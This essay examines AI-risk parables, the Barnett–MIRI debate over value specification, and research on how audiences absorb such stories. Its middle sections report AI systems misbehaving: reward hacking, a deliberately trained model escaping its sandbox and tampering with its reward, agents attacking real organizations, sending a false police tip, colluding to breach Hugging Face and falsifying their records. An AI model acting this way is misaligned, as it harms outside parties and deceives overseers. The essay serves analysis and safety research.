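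The comparison with evolution is easy to pass over because it is the hardest of the four stories to tell. A listener can follow the story of Midas by understanding a single wish. Here she has to distinguish what selection favored from what people want, then apply the same distinction to a machine whose wants she can't observe. If she loses track of it, the story sounds like the old tale of the rebellious servant, with evolution ordering us to breed and us refusing. That reading is wrong because nobody ever received such an order.

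Storytellers who personify natural selection to make it more vivid encourage the mistaken idea that it has intentions people can betray. Yudkowsky, for example, called it the "Evolution Fairy" and a "blind idiot god".

Listeners are also themselves the creatures with the unintended goals, and they probably like having them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Thou Art Godshatter* that it was a good thing people had ended up with love, music and chocolate instead of an obsession with fitness. To feel the warning, listeners have to imagine themselves in the place of natural selection, which has no feelings and can't mind the outcome. The warning is easier to feel in the example of the agent that ran past the coin, because nobody is glad that it reached the wall.

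## Language models and agents put the stories to the test, 2022 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could type in a wish and see how a trained machine interpreted it. A chatbot asked to get an elderly mother out of a burning building would not suggest blowing up the gas main. Skeptics had long said that a machine so intelligent would not make such a stupid mistake, and the new models seemed to prove them right about stories in which a genie takes a wish too literally.

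### Barnett's challenge to MIRI

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett turned this impression into a more exact argument. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) opens with an exchange he had seen many times, in a version he admitted was a caricature. In it, critics say that Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building made common sense look very hard to put into a machine, and that GPT-4 now has plenty of it. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of MIRI, reply that the critics have misread them. They say they always expected a capable AI to understand human values but doubted that it would care about them, and that GPT-4's understanding is no evidence that it cares.

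Barnett accepted that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he thought this answer skipped a step between understanding human values and caring about them. MIRI had called this step value identification, and it requires a function that can rate any outcome roughly as a person would. A machine that only understands human values might lie about them or keep quiet, so its makers couldn't rely on it for these ratings. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers when people asked it which outcomes were good, and Barnett expected that designers could soon use a later model's answers as an adequate statement of what people value. They would still have to make a machine pursue what the function rated highly, but he thought it simpler to make a machine pursue one function than everything people care about.

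His evidence that MIRI had considered this problem hard comes mostly from MIRI's own publications. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk Soares used Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

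Barnett also went back to Bensinger's slogan, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the 2013 essay, the genie cares about the goal its programmers wrote but not about what they meant by it, so the story is about a badly specified goal. By 2023, people were using the slogan to describe a different problem, in which a machine understands a well-specified goal but pursues something else.

Soares remembered the history differently. He said he had long thought that the "lion's share" of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and he recalled people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports both accounts. It warned that understanding the intended goal is not enough, using contraception as an example. It also described writing out an operator's full intentions as implausible, if not impossible, even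 for simple tasks.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted AI would handle language so well so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Yudkowsky said in a 2024 note that the burning-building essay was about how much information human values contain. The note annoyed some later reviewers of Barnett's post. One found it implausible to deny that the essay is a parable about AI. Another complained that such corrections make the young Yudkowsky look like a bad writer with bad readers. Barnett seems to have the stronger case in the historical dispute, since MIRI did present specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. The history doesn't settle how dangerous AI is now, as Barnett said.

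He made the testable prediction that near-future AIs would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or similar tasks, and he offered to consider a bet on how well they could tell good outcomes from bad. A year later he restated his main point more simply, saying that language models usually do what their users mean. MIRI's position is compatible with success on ordinary errands, but it implies that a model could also judge an action correctly and then act against that judgment. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to compare what a model says when asked whether an action is acceptable with what it does when that action would help it finish a task.

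| | Does what people want | Does something else |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly when asked | Barnett's expectation for ordinary tasks | MIRI's worry |
| Judges wrongly when asked | Luck | The literal genie |

If a machine could rate outcomes well but did not care about human values, as MIRI worries, that would not refute Barnett's original argument, because he never claimed that GPT-4 cared about those values. It would show how much work remains after a machine learns to rate outcomes.

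A model's ratings might also be unreliable when an optimizer searches for plans the model will approve. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgment than an ordinary human's, but ordinary humans seldom have to judge plans chosen this way. Suppose a model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If an optimizer submits 100,000 harmful plans, the chance that the model approves at least one is above 99.99%.

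### Training that pays for cheating

Companies now train language models partly on tasks that are scored automatically, reinforcing whatever scores well. If a model can fool the scorer, this training teaches it to do so.

In Anthropic's November 2025 study, permission to cheat during training prevented most of the model's wider misbehavior. Strict instructions not to cheat increased it, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. A likely reason is that a model rewarded for cheating despite a ban also learns to break rules in general. This effect doesn't occur in the wish stories. The man with the Outcome Pump gains little by adding a clause to his wish, but the clause doesn't make the pump more malicious.

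Anthropic later let reward hacking go much further on purpose. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes "Hacker-Opus", a model comparable to the company's large Opus models. Researchers trained it on many of Anthropic's real training tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. They thought an ordinary training run could plausibly produce a similar model at a company that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

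In simulated tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. It stole credentials and attacked internal and external systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked.

The cheating fits the wish story, with the training score as the wish. The researchers rewarded high scores however the model got them, and the model cheated to get them. The weapons advice doesn't fit, because tasks of this kind presumably never rewarded it. The evolution story fits the advice better, since the model came out of training with dispositions that its score didn't measure.

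The tampering doesn't quite match the story of the paperclip maximizer, which defends its goal. A model that rewrites its own reward function isn't protecting the goal its makers gave it. Its goal may instead be a high reward, and rewriting the function is an efficient way to get one.

Hacker-Opus is little guide to how often normal training goes this wrong, because its makers left the weaknesses in. But ordinary models show a milder tendency, which OpenAI calls "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model forms an idea of whoever or whatever is grading it and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. During training, several leading models have reasoned explicitly about their graders without any special prompting. OpenAI's definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake, much as people like sugar, and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal,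 like Bostrom's agent that cooperates only while cooperation is useful. The two could behave identically throughout training.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

In 2026 models did harm outside the laboratory. That September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. Each test asked a model to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, from a fictional target. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. They told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

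One incident comes close to a pure wish story. In an exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it. A genie told to attack a company of that name might have done the same. But when researchers reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A literal genie would have ignored those clues, because they didn't change the wording of the task.

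Claude Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used what it had gained to enter a real security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the task history, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers strengthened the evidence that they were real in the original run, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

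In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that account, writing that it had relied too heavily on "what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to reasoning biased toward whatever let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

Instrumental convergence appears here in a modest form. The models used other people's computers only to reach the flag. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to avoid oversight. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after trying and failing to abandon its task, which a paperclip maximizer would never try to do. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realized that the target was real, but it usually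 carried on in reruns, which suggested that stopping was partly luck.

The rates depend heavily on the situation:

- In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six contained the attacks it then disclosed, or about 1 in 23,500.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).
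- In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

The newer models always wrote beforehand that the exercise was a simulation, which it was, so the 30% may overstate what they would do to a real company. In the British runs, the agents also did things that did not occur in Anthropic's four cases. Fortune (2026) reported that they created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

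Anthropic's investigation offers support for both sides of the 2023 debate. The company used Claude to review 9.2 million records for signs of similar incidents, which is roughly how Barnett expected people to use a model's judgment. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Anthropic also described a test in which Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but later found reasons to do it in a simulated business, which fits MIRI's worry.

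### A false tip to the police

Claude's misbehavior on ordinary websites was less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required payment or permission, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It called most of this behavior "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

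In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It had been assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

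The list of forbidden actions left out false police tips, a gap like the one in Yudkowsky's burning building story. Anthropic could add such tips to the list, but other gaps would remain. A human tester with the same instructions wouldn't have needed a rule against inventing a witness statement. Language models are useful because they normally fill such gaps sensibly. Haiku 4.5 didn't in this run, so the case is an exception to Barnett's claim that models usually do what people mean, though one exception doesn't refute a claim about what is usual. The case isn't an example of instrumental convergence, because the tip gained the model nothing except a completed form.

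### The attack on Hugging Face

In the largest incident of the year, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the attack to a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

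OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within about four hours, they had discovered how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks.

The agents could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI was not running any such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one. Some tried to swap their targets for easier ones, and others tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

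This resembles Bostrom's AI that has made exactly a million paperclips and can't stop checking. The agents had what they needed almost at once, but they couldn't be sure it would count, and they considered breaking into another company a reasonable way to reduce the doubt. In the recounting example, even a small penalty makes the AI stop. Most of these agents evidently gave the harm to Hugging Face too little weight for it to stop them.

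Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized, at least in what they wrote, that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, and joined because it would help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. The version of the findings posted on LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined. These findings are the strongest evidence so far for MIRI's side of the 2023 debate, because the agents' moral judgment was sound and most of them acted against it.

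Unlike a paperclip maximizer, some of the agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to collect information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score, or wanted above all to keep running, wouldn't do that. Wijk and colleagues attributed this behavior to a general inclination to help "peers".

The corporation story fits surprisingly well. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for risky experiments. The group's main project was to pass a test without doing what the test was supposed to measure, as Volkswagen had done. Volkswagen's cover-up ended when an employee told regulators the truth. In a workforce of near-identical copies, a reluctant member is less likely to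 have a colleague who shares its reluctance. One agent did decline, but that didn't stop the attack.

At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed interest in falsifying their records, and about 7% did so in small trials. In a summary for Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, a person who relied on the falsified records would be deceived.

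The evidence has limits. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype the company never intended to release. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the independent findings, and a reader on LessWrong criticized it for demanding such terms. The investigators also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable. They did not examine how training had produced the behavior. Training may have rewarded cheating, which would be goal misspecification, or the agents may have come to value passing tests for its own sake even though training had rewarded honest work.

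Comparing the other cases with the evolution story involves the same uncertainty. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The habit appeared during training but didn't become more common as it continued, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding the habit.

| Case | Wish story | Paperclip maximizer | Evolution story | Corporation story |
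|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker-Opus | Close | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Close | Slight | Unknown | None |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Partial | Partial | Unknown | None |
| False police tip | Partial | None | Unknown | None |
| Hugging Face | Partial | Partial | Unknown | Close |

The entries for the paperclip maximizer are "partial" at best. In the cases rated partial, a model sought access to computers and credentials because they were useful for something else. None of these systems pursued a single arbitrary goal of its own on anything close to a planetary scale. Their goals were small and came from their tasks and scorers. The small goal in the Hugging Face case is a little like making paperclips, since hundreds of capable agents broke into a company to get a pass mark.

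### "Rogue", and Mr. Meeseeks

Commentators on these incidents often made the same point as the wish stories without naming any of them. Chan, in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quoted an expert who said nobody should be surprised when an AI "technically" satisfies an objective in a way its makers didn't intend. Schneier and Raghavan did name the genie and Midas in September, and Walsh returned to Midas in December.

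People on both sides used the paperclip maximizer. Pinker was still using it that autumn to dismiss doom scenarios, while Zvi Mowshowitz thought the year's events had vindicated the people who told such stories. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), he wrote that if somebody had posted the incident as fiction, with its blind humans and "absurd-maximizing" AIs, LessWrong readers would have dismissed it as too obvious. He called it "exactly what has been predicted". That is fair for the general pattern of agents acquiring access they should not have had, but the older stories did not predict that agents would volunteer to fail for one another's benefit.

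Journalists mostly preferred the word "rogue", which revives the image of a rebellious servant that Bostrom had tried to avoid. Fortune quoted a critic of the word, who said that Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". He had a point about rebellion, since the agents were still working on their assignments. But he spoke in August, when Anthropic was still blaming operational failures, and "exactly" now seems too strong. Nobody told Mythos 5 to attack a real security company, and the agents at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. The agents were like an employee who burgles a competitor to meet a sales target, neither rebelling against his employer nor just following instructions.

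A newer comparison is to Mr. Meeseeks, a character in the animated comedy *Rick and Morty* who is neither a rebel nor a genie. A Meeseeks appears when someone presses a button on a box, carries out one request and vanishes. In a 2014 episode, a father named Jerry asks one to help him take two strokes off his golf game. Jerry plays so badly that the Meeseeks can't finish the task. The Meeseeks summons another to help, who summons another, until a crowd of them is fighting over whose fault it is. Eventually they decide to kill Jerry because that would take all the strokes off his game.

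The Meeseeks match the Hugging Face incident better than any of the four older stories do. The trouble starts with an ordinary request that is impossible to fulfill. Many copies of the same helper work on it together, and they turn to drastic measures because they can't report failure and leave. They don't want to survive, so the story also illustrates how a machine could be dangerous without fearing being switched off. Their motive differs from that of the agents, though. The Meeseeks find existence painful and are desperate for it to end, whereas the agents' messages and reasoning were full of excitement at finding one another.

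## What audiences have been shown to take from the stories

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of what people learn from these stories, in which they hear one of the four and then answer questions about its meaning. Writers on every side still make confident claims about it. Yudkowsky thinks people took the paperclip story as a lesson about careless instructions, and Kaplan thinks people fear machines that come alive. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with essays, headlines and campaign messages about AI risk, and from research on metaphors for crime.

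A listener has *recalled* the Midas story if she can retell it. She has *comprehended* it if she can apply its point to a new case, for instance by predicting that a robot scored on the dirt it collects might carry dirt into the house. The story has *persuaded* her if she comes to believe that real AI systems could fail this way, and it has led to *action* if she then writes to her representative or changes her research. The reader who wanted Midas to gild only rocks recalled the story perfectly but missed its point. People can also become worried about AI through a story they have misunderstood, and researchers whose survey covers only worry would count that as a success.

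### Essays, arguments and a lecture

Scott Alexander came closest to a direct test in 2016, when he invited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to take part in a persuasion experiment. *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that about 3,000 people each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a control, was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI rose by half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. All four AI essays raised concern more than the control did, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

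In one of the four essays, Lyle Cantor told the paperclip story, then attributed to the reader the familiar objection that such an intelligent machine would know better, and answered it. He explained in the comments that he had assumed most readers would think this. One reader was offended and stopped reading at that point. She had grown up on science fiction and saw "no earthly reason" why an AI would think like a person. She already accepted the orthogonality thesis, so she had nothing to learn from the story. This is only one reader's reaction, and the experiment can't isolate the effect of the paperclip story, because the essay contained much else and was far shorter than the other three.

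Alexander's questions also make his results hard to interpret. He asked how likely a superintelligent AI was to "turn hostile to humanity", and the average answer rose from 6.4 to 6.8 out of 10. The paperclip maximizer never turns hostile, so a reader who had understood this might have found the question harder to answer than one who had pictured a robot rebellion.

Alexander's participants were also unusual. Only about 2% had never heard of the debate, and many presumably liked his writing. AI Impacts polled ordinary Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* and got less clear results. About 570 people took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. Each estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered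 it and the rest kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3%.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production, placed under a heading for an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The pollsters asked people whether they understood the argument they had read, but people who have misunderstood an argument will usually say they understood it.

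Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand raised estimates more than arguments about new agents with bad goals. This gives slight support to using stories about corporations rather than paperclips, though AI Impacts called the whole exercise "small and scrappy". In its first poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. Outside an experiment, people who hear about the paperclip maximizer often hear soon afterward that the idea is silly, so the first poll may be more useful to storytellers.

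A lecture at Harvard in March 2026 produced larger shifts. Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which relies heavily on evolution, and then answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk from largely unimpeded AI development rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

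People who choose to attend a talk with that title are not a typical audience, and the survey had no comparison group. The speaker was also one of the survey's two authors, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to report more worry after hearing him. They did not ask attendees what they had learned about evolution, or why those who changed their minds had done so.

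### Researchers who dislike philosophy

Stories may work less well on the people who build AI systems. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 machine-learning researchers go through eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. They complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears, and lacked empirical evidence.

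Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* ranked in the middle. Its comparison with King Midas is only part of one sentence, so the rating is weak evidence of how researchers took the story. An essay by Ajeya Cotra received the second-lowest rating. It explains the problem through an analogy in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest applicants from the schemers.

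The same analogy seems to have done better with other readers. Wilson reports on the Effective Altruism Forum that 52% of participants in a pilot study became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article based on the analogy. The two results are compatible, because researchers can dislike an essay that worries other people. Readers of the LessWrong version of Gates and Burns's study similarly objected that its ratings measured approval, not whether anyone's mind had changed. The winning entry, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, contained little about AI risk and may have pleased researchers partly for that reason.

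Many AI experts don't know the terms for the ideas that the stories are meant to illustrate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", though some of the others may know the idea without the term. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lower concern, but people who think a subject is unimportant also tend not to read about it.

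### Campaign messages and a real incident

Campaigners have tested messages on larger and more varied groups. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans, who saw them in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction did worst.

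This method ranks messages against one another, so a low rank doesn't show that a message fails to persuade people. Suppose 70% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 60% after reading about extinction. The extinction message would rank lower but still persuade most people. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction message's low rank to people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and their lack of personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. All three explanations are plausible, but the test didn't distinguish among them. It also didn't measure action, since choosing a message on a screen is much easier than calling a politician.

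Last summer's attack on Hugging Face gave campaigners a real event to describe. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, the firm replaced these citations with an account of the attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

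The result agrees with the AI Impacts poll, in which the appeal to expert opinion did worse than any other argument. It is still weak evidence, because Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script at the same time.

Participants who heard about the attack began mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a film in which trucks turn on people. The August script had brought up Hollywood, which probably encouraged them. Even so, the comparisons suggest that some people interpreted a true story about agents trying to pass a test as the old story of machines that rebel. The script described a model "escaping" and deceiving people, and a listener would need to hear about the scorer and the flags to understand why it did so. A real incident may persuade people better than a fable but be no easier to understand.

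*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the only evidence here that readers took in what they read. One group of 100 Americans received alarming articles about AI. The articles explained how AI systems exploit proxies and why they might seek power, compared their behavior to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and described an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Ninety-seven of the 100 correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the articles.

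These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more worried about people losing control of AI, the packet's main subject. With 97 people, a modest change could easily have gone undetected. The researchers also asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, which could explain part of any change or lack of change.

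Critics say that describing machines in human terms, as in "the AI wants paperclips", misleads the public. In the rest of the experiment, Hou and colleagues gave 718 other participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, some written in human terms and some not. The wording had little or no effect on their opinions. But reading a neutral explainer in a single sitting is a mild test, and a story whose main character is a machine with a goal might have a stronger effect.

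### Crime as a beast or a virus

Research on metaphor suggests that a story might change which remedy people prefer, even if it doesn't change how worried they are. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), participants read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it, with the same statistics in both versions. Those who read the beast version were more likely to suggest catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to suggest finding the causes and reforming schools or reducing poverty.

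A single metaphorical word in the crime report was enough to produce the effect. Asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a report without the metaphor had no effect, so the word had to be part of how they understood the crime. Putting the metaphor in the last sentence instead of the first also had no effect on what people wanted to find out next. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. According to *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up by the same researchers, only about 5% named it as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics.

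If stories about AI work in the same way, each could suggest its own remedy. The genie story would suggest more careful wording, and the corporation story would suggest regulation. The reader who offered Midas a better wish did what this research would predict, taking the remedy from the story, where the problem is a badly worded wish and the obvious solution is to reword it.

It would be rash to rely on this, because the crime results are disputed. The original researchers repeated their experiments and got similar results, reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, a 2014 paper by another team, added a version with no metaphor and, in some experiments, asked people's views beforehand. It reported no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people favor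 tougher enforcement whichever version they saw. By analogy, any alarming text about AI might make people more worried, and the choice of story might matter very little. Alexander's four essays are consistent with that.

### Do the stories distract from present harms?

Others have made Ted Chiang's complaint about misplaced attention more directly. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing problems. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* applied the criticism to thought experiments. The academic said that books like Bostrom's contain "wonderful stories", which make their subject easy to talk about, but that this subject is not necessarily the greatest risk.

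Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make people less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

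In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers take present harms less seriously, at least within one sitting.

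Other surveys also suggest that people can worry about both. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, January 2026) reported that 69% of American voters wanted major penalties for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% wanted them for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Some campaigners now use one concern to lead into the other. The Engagious script, for example, began with jobs and harm to children before it reached Hugging Face.

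The critics were complaining about institutions as much as about readers, so these findings don't fully answer them. A legislature has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on studying biased software. Experiments on individual readers can't detect that kind of competition. Researchers would have to compare how legislators, newspapers and funders divided their time and money before and after talk of extinction became common. Even then, they would have trouble separating the effect of the stories from that of the technology, which was changing quickly over the same years.

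### A study that would answer the question

A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of six texts of equal length and difficulty: a wish story, the paperclip maximizer, the evolution story, the corporation story, an account of a real incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, or something unrelated to AI. Participants would first retell the text in their own words, to test recall before later questions could give them hints. They would then answer questions about new cases, one for each of the five claims.

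| Claim | Question | Answer that shows comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| A stated objective omits things people care about | A city scores its automatic snowplows on miles cleared per hour. What could go wrong? | They may damage something the score ignores, such as parked cars |
| Intelligence doesn't supply good goals | A machine that only wants to sort stamps becomes far more intelligent. What does it do? | It finds better ways to sort stamps |
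| Most goals give reasons to gain resources and resist change | One capable machine wants to predict the weather and another wants to write songs. What else might both want? | More computers, and to stay switched on |
| Training may give another goal | A robot earned points for picking ripe fruit, and all the ripe fruit in training was red. What might it do among ripe green pears? | Leave them, because it learned to pick red fruit |
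| A capable system may be hard to correct | Engineers notice that a capable system has a bad goal. Why might they fail to fix it? | It may foresee the repair and prevent it |

Researchers should ask participants what the writer of the text would predict, and ask separately whether they agree. A skeptic could then get full marks for comprehension without being persuaded. To measure action, researchers could pay each participant a small bonus and let them donate it to a group working on AI safety. They should repeat the main questions a month later, as Alexander did, and ask whether participants already knew the story, since nearly everyone has heard of Midas.

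The sample would have to be fairly large. Suppose half of the people who read the unrelated text answer a question correctly, and researchers want to detect a story that raises this to 60%. For a single comparison, they need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But five texts and five claims make 25 comparisons with the control group, so one or two would probably look significant by luck. A stricter threshold that allows for this raises the requirement to about 765 people per group, or 4,600 in all, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

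The study could also test Yudkowsky's complaint about the paperclip factory by splitting the paperclip readers in half. One half would read the factory version, and the other would read the squiggle version, in which the training goes wrong. If he is right, the squiggle readers should do better on the question about the pears.
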